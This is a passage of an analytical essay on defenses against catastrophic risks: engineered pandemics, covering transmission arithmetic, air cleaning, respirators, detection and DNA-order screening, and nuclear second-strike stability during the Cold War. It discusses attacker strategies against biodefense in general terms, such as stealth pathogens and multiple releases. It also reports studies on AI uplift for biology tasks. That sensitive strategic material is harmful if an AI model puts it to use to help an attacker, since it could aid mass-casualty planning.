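People can replace any part of a program because they wrote all of it, but they cannot redesign the human body. The instructions for a vaccine can be sent around the world in seconds, like a software patch, but the vaccine itself requires factories, refrigerators and people to give the injections. Even at 50 million doses a day, giving one dose to each of 8 billion people would take more than five months. In that time, an outbreak that doubled every five days could grow from one case to billions. Late adopters also matter more than they do with software, because an unvaccinated town can keep a virus circulating and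 give it time to mutate.

Explosives resemble the missile case. Stopping one bomber leaves the next just as dangerous, so defenders have to stop each one. If attackers and guards both double in number, and each guard is as effective as before, about twice as many bombs go off. However much both sides invested, defenders could never cover every target, because an attacker could use a homemade nuclear bomb wherever people gather. Better AI would not change this unless it led to a way to disable the bomb or to detect it from a distance.

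Defense against a virus could still come closer to the software pattern if it did not depend on knowing the virus. An air filter works against germs that nobody has seen before, much as a proof rules out software flaws that nobody has found. But the filters would have to be installed before the outbreak, and someone would have to pay for them in millions of buildings.

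## Could defenses stop an engineered pandemic?

Biology is the best real-world test of whether to rely on defense or policing. A nuclear bomb made from household materials is probably impossible, and a cyberattack probably could not kill billions of people. A virus might kill that many, as in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" example of a five-person team. But every such virus has to spread from person to person, and defenders can start blocking transmission before they know which virus is coming.

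*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022) estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a known virus in 2022. They did not know which virus to assemble, because nobody had credibly identified one likely to start a new pandemic. At Bostrom's rate of one willing attacker per million people, there would be a 3 percent chance that the 30,000 included one. The true chance may be higher, since people with a motive can seek out the training. A member with graduate training in virology started Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program. If new tools gave 30 million people the same ability, about 30 of them would be willing attackers at Bostrom's rate.

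### The number that decides an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, so defenders can succeed without preventing every infection. They need to block a share of transmission greater than 1 − 1/R.

Each defense reduces the transmission that the others leave. If cleaning the air halves transmission and masks cut the rest by 40 percent, together they lower an R of 3 to 0.9 (3 × 0.5 × 0.6). A hundred cases would then lead to about 900 more before the outbreak ended. The same measures would lower an R of 12 only to 3.6, and a hundred cases would lead to more than 36 million new ones in the tenth round of infection.

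The table applies this to three diseases. The Covid and smallpox values come from *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which Esvelt co-wrote.

| Disease, with no immunity | R | Share of transmission to block | R after both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Covid | 2.8 | 64% | 0.8 |
| Smallpox | 3.5 to 6 | 71 to 83% | 1.05 to 1.8 |
| A virus as contagious as measles | 12 | 92% | 3.6 |

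This arithmetic is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the measures work everywhere. If a quarter of infections happen at home, where people have no filters and wear no masks, a virus with an R of 3 would still have an R of about 1.4. The arithmetic also assumes that halving the virus in the air halves the number of infections, which is true only when exposure is light. Someone who breathes in an average of three infectious doses has a 95 percent chance of infection, and halving the exposure lowers that chance only to 78 percent.

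### Cleaning the air

In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus depends on how often clean air replaces the old air. Raising the rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the amount of virus by about two-thirds. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending at least five changes an hour. Airliners have more than 20, and Esvelt notes that they were much safer than other indoor spaces during the Covid pandemic. But matching that rate in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy, and even very good ventilation does little to protect two people talking face to face.

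Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometers, might do more. It kills viruses and bacteria, but the outermost layer of skin and the surface of the eye absorb it. A dose of one or two millijoules per square centimeter eliminates about 90 percent of germs in the air or on surfaces. An American body that sets workplace safety limits allows 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin a day. Spread over eight hours, that would be enough to eliminate 90 percent of germs every one to two minutes. The main international limit is about one-twentieth of that, so the same dose would take 20 to 40 minutes.

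The lamps can clean a room's air in a minute or two, but the virus in someone's breath can reach a person across the table within seconds. Esvelt therefore expects that the lamps available in 2022 would not be enough on their own against a virus as contagious as measles. He suggests brighter lamps that switch on only when people talk, cough or sneeze. These would require higher safety limits and light-emitting diodes at least 50 times as efficient as those of 2022. As of that year, nobody had tested how well the light prevents infections among people in real buildings.

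Cost is another obstacle. Esvelt put the price of the lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. The United States has roughly 9 billion square meters of commercial floor space, so installing them in all of it would cost about $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. That is three to six times the $300 billion that Esvelt says common infections cost the American economy each year. At those prices, the lamps would make sense only in crowded places. If they became much cheaper, employers would have a reason to buy them just to prevent colds and flu, which would help solve the problem of who pays for defense.

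In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman imagines homes and workplaces built somewhat like the most secure biological laboratories, with powerful filters, sterilization at the doors and protective suits for going outside. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of homes in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, giving everyone on Earth 100 square feet of such space, about what the average person in India has for housing, would cost $800 trillion, or roughly seven years of world output.

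Mass production might cut the price of this defense severalfold, and Shulman expects AI and robots to make the world far richer. He guesses that some rich countries could build it with present technology if they had years of warning and mobilized as they did for World War II. His sketch shows that a nearly complete defense is physically possible, but hardly anyone would pay for it before a disaster.

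*The four pillars*, a plan for biological defense posted on the forum LessWrong, looks for cheaper emergency defenses. Households might make filters from insulation and use furnace fans to push air through them. Triethylene glycol, which factories already make in large amounts, seems to kill germs as a vapor and to be safe to breathe. The plan's goal is a guide that would let randomly chosen people make a building at least 1,000 times safer within two weeks, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

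### Respirators for essential workers

Most people can stay home during a deadly outbreak, but only if others keep delivering food, water and power. Esvelt estimates that essential workers, including health workers, make up just over 10 percent of the US population, or about 35 million people. If too many of them died or refused to work, people staying home would have to go out for supplies and would spread the virus further.

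Ordinary N95 masks would not be enough. In theory they block 95 percent of particles, but Gopal and colleagues cite measurements of 79 to 90 percent for coronavirus particles when people wear them correctly and 57 to 86 percent when they wear them loosely. *The four pillars* favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. They cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and typically let through less than 1 percent of particles. If both people in a conversation wore one, exposure would fall by a factor of 10,000.

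Gopal and colleagues disagree. They argue that most users would not get even a tenfold reduction, because the masks must be fitted to each face and nobody could do that quickly for tens of millions of workers. Tight masks also cause headaches and skin reactions in over 90 percent of people who wear them for long periods. Gopal and colleagues would instead develop a respirator that blows clean air over the face, so that air leaks outward.

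The disagreement matters most for very contagious diseases. Esvelt estimates that a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. If both wore masks, and each mask reduced exposure a hundredfold, one unit would remain. If each mask reduced exposure only tenfold, 100 units would remain, which would probably be enough to infect the person.

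| Respirator | Price each | Cost for 35 million US workers | Cost for a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric | $50 | $1.75 billion | $40 billion |
| Blown-air model that Gopal and colleagues want | $200 (target) | $7 billion | $160 billion |
| Blown-air models on sale now | $600 to $2,500 | $21 billion to $88 billion | $480 billion to $2 trillion |

Even $7 billion is small next to a rich country's defense budget. *The four pillars* sets a goal of stockpiling 30 million elastomeric respirators in the United States by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Workers must also get the respirators quickly and trust them. Gopal and colleagues warn that a few widely shared stories of workers who infected their families could keep others at home, even if the respirators worked well.

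### Early warning and vaccines

Every virus and bacterium carries genetic material, so sequencing all the DNA and RNA in sewage can detect even previously unknown germs. A genetic fragment that becomes exponentially more common suggests that a germ is spreading. Esvelt estimates that the United States could monitor wastewater at all 328 ports of entry for under $1 billion a year, and that a basic system at air hubs around the world might cost only tens of millions. Shulman expects sequencing to become cheap enough by about 2050 for many countries to monitor individual buildings.

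Existing systems are more modest. In 2021 the CDC began swabbing volunteers among arriving air travelers to look for new Covid variants, and it later began testing wastewater from aircraft too. *The four pillars* sets a goal of detecting any new germ by the time it has infected 0.1 percent of the world's population, or 8 million people. If infections doubled every three days, half the world would be infected 27 days later.

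A month's warning is useful only if people act on it. In the Italian town of Vò, officials tested everyone early in the Covid pandemic and isolated the infected. Shulman reports that the share of residents infected fell from 3 percent to 0.3 percent in ten days.

Vaccines would usually come too late to stop the first wave. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and delivery take much longer. The American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days. A hundred days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of Covid, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. An attacker could speed up the early spread by releasing a virus at several airports.

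Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how much the other defenses slow the spread. The table shows how long an outbreak would take to grow from 1,000 to a billion new cases per round of infection, assuming each round takes five days and immunity does not slow growth.

| R after other defenses | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|
| 12 | 28 days |
| 3.6 | 54 days |
| 1.5 | 170 days |
| 1.2 | 379 days |

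Lowering R from 12 to 3.6 delays the spread by less than a month. Lowering it to 1.5 would leave time for a vaccine that took 100 days, and probably time to give many of the injections. Air cleaning and masks can therefore be worth having even if they don't bring R below 1, but only if they bring it fairly close.

### Would Buterin's 2042 outbreak end in two months?

The virus in Buterin's 2042 scenario could have been five times worse than Covid, but filters have already made indoor air much cleaner. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, which brings R below 1. Buterin does not give a starting value for R, so any calculation has to use a range of values.

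Suppose that people mix at random and the careful 60 percent neither catch nor spread the virus. The other 40 percent still infect one another, so R falls to 40 percent of what it was. For R to end up below 1, the filters alone must bring it below 2.5. They would need to block 17 percent of transmission for a virus that starts with an R of 3, and 79 percent for one that starts with an R of 12.

Ending the outbreak in two months is much harder. If 10,000 people were infected when the precautions began and each round of transmission took five days, R would have to be about 0.46 for the virus to be nearly gone after 12 rounds. With an R of 0.9, that would take more than a year. To reach 0.46, the filters alone would have to lower R to about 1.2, which means blocking 61 percent of transmission for the less contagious virus and 90 percent for the more contagious one.

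The careless 40 percent may also spend most of their time with one another. In the extreme case, other people's precautions would not slow the virus among them at all. The scenario is therefore plausible for a virus about as contagious as early Covid, provided that clean air accounts for most of the reduction in transmission. For a virus like measles, clean air would have to account for nearly all of the reduction, and no country has built air-cleaning systems that effective.

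### How an attacker could stay ahead

An attacker could choose a disease that spreads long before it causes symptoms. Gopal and colleagues call this a "Stealth" pandemic and compare it to a fast-spreading HIV, which usually takes eight to ten years to cause AIDS. No known natural disease combines fast spread with such a long delay before symptoms. The germ would not need to be very contagious, because people would take no precautions. Sequencing could reveal it, but officials would then have to order costly measures while nobody was ill, to prevent harm that might appear only after they had left office. Clean air would help more than masks, because it works even if people don't believe in the threat.

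Releasing several viruses at once would multiply the work of making vaccines and tests, but it would affect filters, respirators and ultraviolet light much less. Shulman points out that such general defenses are also less likely to help attackers than research into particular germs, because people can build a better filter without working out how an attack might succeed.

Air filters can't stop diseases that don't spread through the air, such as HIV, which has killed about 36 million people. *The four pillars* argues that the lungs are still the weakest point, because people can't stop breathing, while clean water and sanitation have largely controlled other routes in rich countries. That argument is weaker for poor countries and for germs that could live in soil or dust, such as hypothetical mirror bacteria.

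The most likely failure is that countries buy the defenses too late. Shulman expects them to spend more as the danger becomes clearer. That would work if small attacks came before large ones, but the first serious attack could be the worst. A partial defense can also deter attackers if it is well known. Esvelt argues that governments can deter most attackers by threatening to catch them, but can deter people who want mass death only by convincing them that an attack would fail.

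### How AI changes the contest

AI has helped novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The group with AI was about four times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Nearly 90 percent of participants said safeguards had not made it much harder to get sensitive information.

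*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study in which 153 people with little experience attempted tasks in a real laboratory that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooled across all the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

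That experiment used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date, but more recent assessments still find a gap between knowledge and practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that AI already helps with information almost as much as it can, while its effect on the whole process of making a weapon remains low and uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published case of a new human pathogen designed by AI that worked in the laboratory, although AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria. The review also cites researchers who think the difficulty of laboratory work is overstated.

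The people who could do the most harm with AI may already be experts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The physician Céline Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) counts five cases and stresses that the company acted voluntarily. Panjabi (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger action.

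Accidents could also become more common as more people do advanced work. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organization GovAI, raises concerns about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety systems. Policing aimed at people with violent motives would miss them, but air filters and respirators protect against a virus whether its release was deliberate or accidental.

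AI also helps defenders. Researchers used AI models during the Covid pandemic to predict which variants would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also report that Claude has designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. But designing a vaccine already takes only a day. The hardest remaining work for defenders, as for attackers, is physical, so AI will help defenders most if it also speeds up testing, manufacturing and delivery.

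### Checking DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. This step turns a design on a computer into a physical substance, so it is a natural place to stop an attacker. Companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

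Screening DNA orders falls somewhere between defense and policing. In Bostrom's terms, it stabilizes the vulnerability without removing it, but it checks purchases, not people's daily lives. SecureDNA, a foundation Esvelt co-founded, fits Buterin's program well because it uses cryptography to let companies screen orders without exposing their customers' designs or the list of dangerous sequences.

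The screening of DNA orders has gaps. In 2022 some suppliers did not belong to the industry group whose members screen orders, and in 2026 Gounder still found weaknesses in DNA screening and federal rules. Many screening systems look for resemblance to known threats, but Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that work like those threats and look different, so screening will have to predict what a sequence does. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site. Esvelt would build screening into every machine, while Bostrom would have a few closely monitored providers make the DNA instead.

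Bostrom also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licenses for amateur biologists. He expects staff checks to help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when only specialists can use it. Esvelt also proposes ending funding for searches for viruses that could cause pandemics and banning the relevant experiments by treaty, because skilled attackers don't currently know which viruses to use and could learn this from a published list.

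If 30 people worldwide were willing and able to attack, and screening had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one got through. Clean air and respirators would then have to keep the outbreak small.

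## How did survivable nuclear forces weaken the incentive to strike first?

An engineered virus is most dangerous in the hands of people who don't care whether they survive. Governments with nuclear weapons usually do care, but fear could still lead them to start a catastrophic war. In the worst case, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", whoever attacks first destroys the other side's weapons and escapes retaliation. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Neither could protect its cities from the other's warheads, but both could protect the weapons they would use to retaliate.

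### The fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the incentive to strike first with a story in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

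In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which neither side achieves surprise is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. The last column of the table extends this example to countries that are certain to retaliate, so a surprise attack gains nothing.

| What countries A and B do | Payoffs to A and B if surprise prevents retaliation | Payoffs to A and B if retaliation is certain |
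|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A attacks, B waits | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| B attacks, A waits | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Both attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, because peace is worth more than victory. But if B is going to attack, A does better by attacking. When surprise prevents retaliation and the chance that B will attack is p, A can expect:

waiting = 1 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 1 − 1.5p

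attacking = 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.5p

Attacking is the better choice for A once p, the chance that B attacks, is above 50 percent. If surprise were worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, that threshold would fall to 10 percent. When retaliation is certain, waiting is worth 1 − p and attacking is worth 0, so A should wait unless B is sure to attack. War is still as terrible as before, but a government that fears attack no longer gains by striking first.

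Schelling found that mutual fear does not build up step by step, as he had expected, if both sides calculate coolly and know the risks. If both know that A has a 60 percent chance of attacking through madness or error, B should attack first. A knows this and attacks too, so war is certain. If the chance is 40 percent on each side, both wait, and fear adds nothing to the original risk.

Fear can build gradually if governments are nervous or their warning systems are imperfect. A government that becomes more worried about an attack may act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may act on weaker evidence too.

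A country can therefore gain by helping its enemy protect the enemy's weapons. Schelling compares the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s, the American ability to retaliate depended on bombers that an attacker could destroy before they took off. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a study from RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, examined how the location of bases affected losses on the ground, among other costs. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target, but they were easier to attack and had less warning. The Air Force brought many of its bombers home and used the foreign bases mainly for refueling.

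Bomber bases in the United States were also vulnerable. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) modeled a night attack by 148 Soviet bombers flying low through gaps in American radar coverage. After allowing for breakdowns, navigation errors and air defenses, the analysts estimated that 102 bombs would explode over their targets and that the United States would lose 95 percent of its aircraft. The main bomber force was on just 29 bases. Radar would give about 30 minutes' warning on average, but most of the bombers needed many hours to prepare for combat.

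Official war games had been more reassuring, partly because they often assumed that Soviet bombers would fly straight into the areas with the best radar. RAND estimated that protecting American bombers would cost about 5 percent of what the government already planned to spend on them and their defenses.

The modeled attack required Soviet bombers to arrive almost together without anyone raising the alarm, and many crews to fly one way and escape to Mexico or to waiting submarines. The study is good evidence that American bombers were vulnerable, but not that Soviet leaders were likely to try such an attack.

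Wohlstetter (1958; published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that two countries with hydrogen bombs would not automatically deter each other, contrary to what many people believed. A journalist had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles, even in a very strong shelter.

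Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy targets that may be protected by shelters. If 80 percent of the weapons that reached each of the last five hurdles got past it, only about a third would destroy their targets. Counting weapons before a war could therefore be very misleading. Schelling wrote that 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

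### Bombers in the air

An attack on runways could not destroy bombers that were already flying. Wohlstetter calculated from public records that an average of about 4 percent of American bombers were in the air in 1956, though many people thought a third always were. Keeping a third in the air would have been extremely expensive. From 1961, about a dozen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons took off every day under Operation Chrome Dome.

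The Air Force had already adopted a procedure called "fail-safe" to keep a false alarm from starting a war. Bombers that took off after a warning would turn back unless they received an order to continue. If they had instead continued unless recalled, one broken radio could have started a war.

The procedure could not prevent crashes. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refueling plane near Palomares in Spain, and two of its four hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, and the United States then ended the flights.

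Between 1950 and the Thule crash, Air Force planes had 25 accidents involving nuclear weapons, some of them on training or transport flights. None caused a nuclear explosion, but 25 accidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if each had carried an 11 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of getting through all 25 without one. The true risk was probably lower, since some of the early bombs did not have their nuclear cores in place.

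Safety conflicted with readiness even when weapons were on the ground. According to a 1986 history of weapons safety quoted by the National Security Archive, the government could not claim to take every possible safety measure as long as the military kept assembled weapons ready for combat. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that keeping forces alert, dispersed and mobile would reduce the risk of a deliberate attack but increase the risk of an accidental war.

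### Missiles in silos

Ballistic missiles made the problem of warning much worse. Wohlstetter and Hoffman concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defenses planned for American bombers would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no warning. One solution was to put American missiles in underground concrete silos. Early missiles often missed by several miles, which hardly mattered against a large city but could leave a silo intact.

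Large numbers of missiles also helped, as Schelling showed with a simple calculation. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Half | About 200 |
| 400 | Three-quarters | About 800 |
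| 800 | Seven-eighths | About 2,400 |

Either country could be tempted to strike if each had 200 missiles, but with 800 each, neither would have nearly enough to strike safely, and secretly building the 1,600 more it needed would be hard. A partial disarmament agreement could therefore make war more likely. Schelling thought his simplified model showed that fewer weapons are not always safer, though he did not think it was a strong argument for arms races.

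The calculation assumes one warhead per missile. In the 1970s both superpowers began to deploy missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and some later carried ten. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Each silo then has a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), so on average 16 survive. The attacker has used 800 warheads, but with ten on each missile, it has launched only 80 missiles. If it also started with 400 missiles, it has 320 left.

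This example probably overstates the attacker's success. The two warheads might not fail independently, because the first explosion could disable the second warhead or a guidance fault could make both miss. Even 16 surviving missiles could destroy 16 cities. But a leader convinced that war was coming might still prefer to face 16 missiles rather than 400.

Silos also brought a new danger. They can't move, and a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. A government that doubted its silos would survive had a reason to launch its missiles as soon as its warning system reported an attack, and nobody could call them back if the report was wrong. Bostrom also notes that enough silos to guarantee one side's retaliation might enable it to carry out a first strike against the other.

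### Submarines and trucks

The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960. An attacker could not aim at it without knowing where it was. In the 1980s an American Ohio-class submarine carried 24 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or up to 192 in all. That is 12 times as many as the 16 surviving silos would hold with one warhead each, and four times as many as they would hold with three each.

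The early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to be much use against silos. Schelling considered this an advantage, because a weapon that can destroy only cities gives its owner no reason to use it first. He thought Americans should want Soviet submarines to be safe from attack too. The US Navy had to look for ways to find enemy submarines, he wrote, but the country might do well to hope that no such ways existed.

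The weak point of submarines was communication. An attacker might jam the radio signals or destroy the command centers, leaving crews without orders. The United States addressed this partly by making its crews physically able to launch without a code from outside, which increased the risk of an unauthorized launch. Submarine missiles also became more accurate. The Trident II, which entered service in 1990, could threaten silos, so submarines could now help with a first strike as well as retaliate.

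In 1985 the Soviet Union began to deploy long-range missiles on trucks. According to Bostrom, this made the nuclear balance somewhat more stable. Once the trucks had left their garages, an attacker could no longer rely on a fixed list of targets. But the trucks needed some warning to leave in time, and in a crisis the other side could mistake their leaving for preparations to attack. Wohlstetter had worried much earlier that moving weapons by road would make accidents more likely. Hidden weapons also complicate arms control, because inspectors who keep track of them may reveal where they are.

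### What this kind of protection requires

All these measures protected weapons, which was much easier than protecting people. Schelling pointed out that nobody can hide Chicago or bury it in a blast-proof cavern. A 50 percent chance of saving the city would be discouraging, but a defense that saved half the missiles might be enough to deter an attack. He compared this situation to an exchange of hostages, since each country threatened the other's population.

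In Bostrom's terms, survivable forces left the vulnerability open, so safety still depended on both sides choosing not to attack.

Deterrence is easier to maintain when few countries have nuclear weapons. Two countries form only one pair that could go to war, whereas the nine that have nuclear weapons today form 36. If one of three rivals builds a force large enough to survive a joint attack by the other two, each of them might see it as preparation for a first strike.

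A country must also know whom to retaliate against. Radar can track a missile back toward its launch site, but a bomb in a shipping container might leave no clear trail. Schelling cites the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns on the further danger that a third country might provoke a war between two others by staging an attack that each blamed on the other.

The threat of retaliation deters only leaders who want to survive and believe that retaliation would be worse than waiting. It would do nothing to deter the apocalyptic residual. Wohlstetter warned that it could fail even with rational leaders. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so its leaders might accept a weak retaliation if they thought the alternative was a crushing defeat.

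Warning has to be reliable too, because bombers need it to take off and trucks need it to disperse. But a system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will also produce false alarms. A survivable force makes these less dangerous because, as Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), a country that can retaliate after an attack does not have to react before it is sure the attack is real.

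### Success or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bostrom reports that many strategists credit this partly to the fairly secure second-strike forces that both superpowers had by the mid-1960s. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came before then, which fits this explanation, but much else changed after the crisis, including the two governments setting up a direct communication link in 1963.

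President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to Theodore Sorensen, one of his closest advisers. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians, along with an estimate of 100 million deaths. With three such crises, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 13 to 30 percent.

These odds are only impressions, though. The journalist Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, concluded that by the end Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side", according to Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008). Both were looking for a way out. A deliberate war therefore seems less likely than Kennedy's odds suggest, but an accidental one remained possible. At the height of the crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine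 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

False alarms continued after both sides could retaliate. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Both cases support Schelling's argument for forces that can wait out a warning and still retaliate, although people still had to choose to wait.

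The peace since then has been too short to settle the question. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1965, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 54 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still have been 16 percent. The selection effect described earlier also applies, though less strongly than for extinction.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was far more confident. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that it might even be better if more countries slowly acquired nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He thought that states could easily build forces able to survive an attack, and that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one" (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest). If he is right, the 16 silos in the earlier example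 would be enough to deter an attack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied to Waltz that more nuclear powers would mean more chances for accidents, misjudgments and failures inside military organizations. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observes that in a debate between the two, Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. But that gives Sagan an advantage only if a failure is reasonably likely. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, despite many other conflicts involving nuclear powers.

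John Mueller, another political scientist, doubts that the weapons made much difference. He argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the peace anyway. Thirty years later, he wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* that strategists had overestimated "the delicacy of the balance of terror".

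Mueller's view makes the Cold War look less dangerous, but also makes it weaker evidence that the threat of retaliation can restrain a government with much to gain from war. Bostrom imagines a technology that would make a nuclear attack hugely profitable, for example by making land or raw materials much more valuable. In Schelling's table, a successful surprise attack might then be worth 2 instead of 0.5. Each country would do best by attacking even if it were certain that the other would wait, and only the threat of retaliation would hold it back. If Mueller is right about the superpowers, deterrence never had to overcome such a strong incentive during the Cold War.

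## Could the protection of a second strike be lost, or be missing for other weapons?

Silos, submarines and trucks protect a country's ability to retaliate only while its enemies cannot hit the silos or find the submarines and trucks. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that both have become much easier. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

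### Better aim

The table applies these estimates to an attack on 200 silos.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 | 166 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 1 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

A warhead that missed its target could once disable the next one when it exploded. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why Lieber and Press think this is no longer a problem. Modern warheads sometimes break down in flight but practically never miss, so a failed warhead leaves the way clear for another. Better aim also allows smaller explosions, set off high enough above the ground to cause little fallout. Fewer civilians would die, which might make a leader more willing to order an attack.

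*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for how much a country must stand to gain before a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, then:

smallest worthwhile gain = (cost of attacking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 by attacking and would lose another 100 if the target retaliated. For an attack to be worthwhile, the gain must be at least 910 if π is 10 percent, 102 if it is 50 percent, 12 if it is 90 percent and 2 if it is 99 percent. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, but a leader who expected to be attacked would strike for a smaller gain.

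### Tracking submarines and trucks

Accuracy is useless against a target nobody can find, and most strategists assumed nobody could find submarines or missile trucks. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the US military had quietly become good at finding them.

Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The US Navy listened for them with networks of undersea microphones. At a certain depth, sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss, because differences in temperature and pressure keep bending it back into the same layer of water. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and an American submarine could then follow it, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with submarines they were following at least three times.

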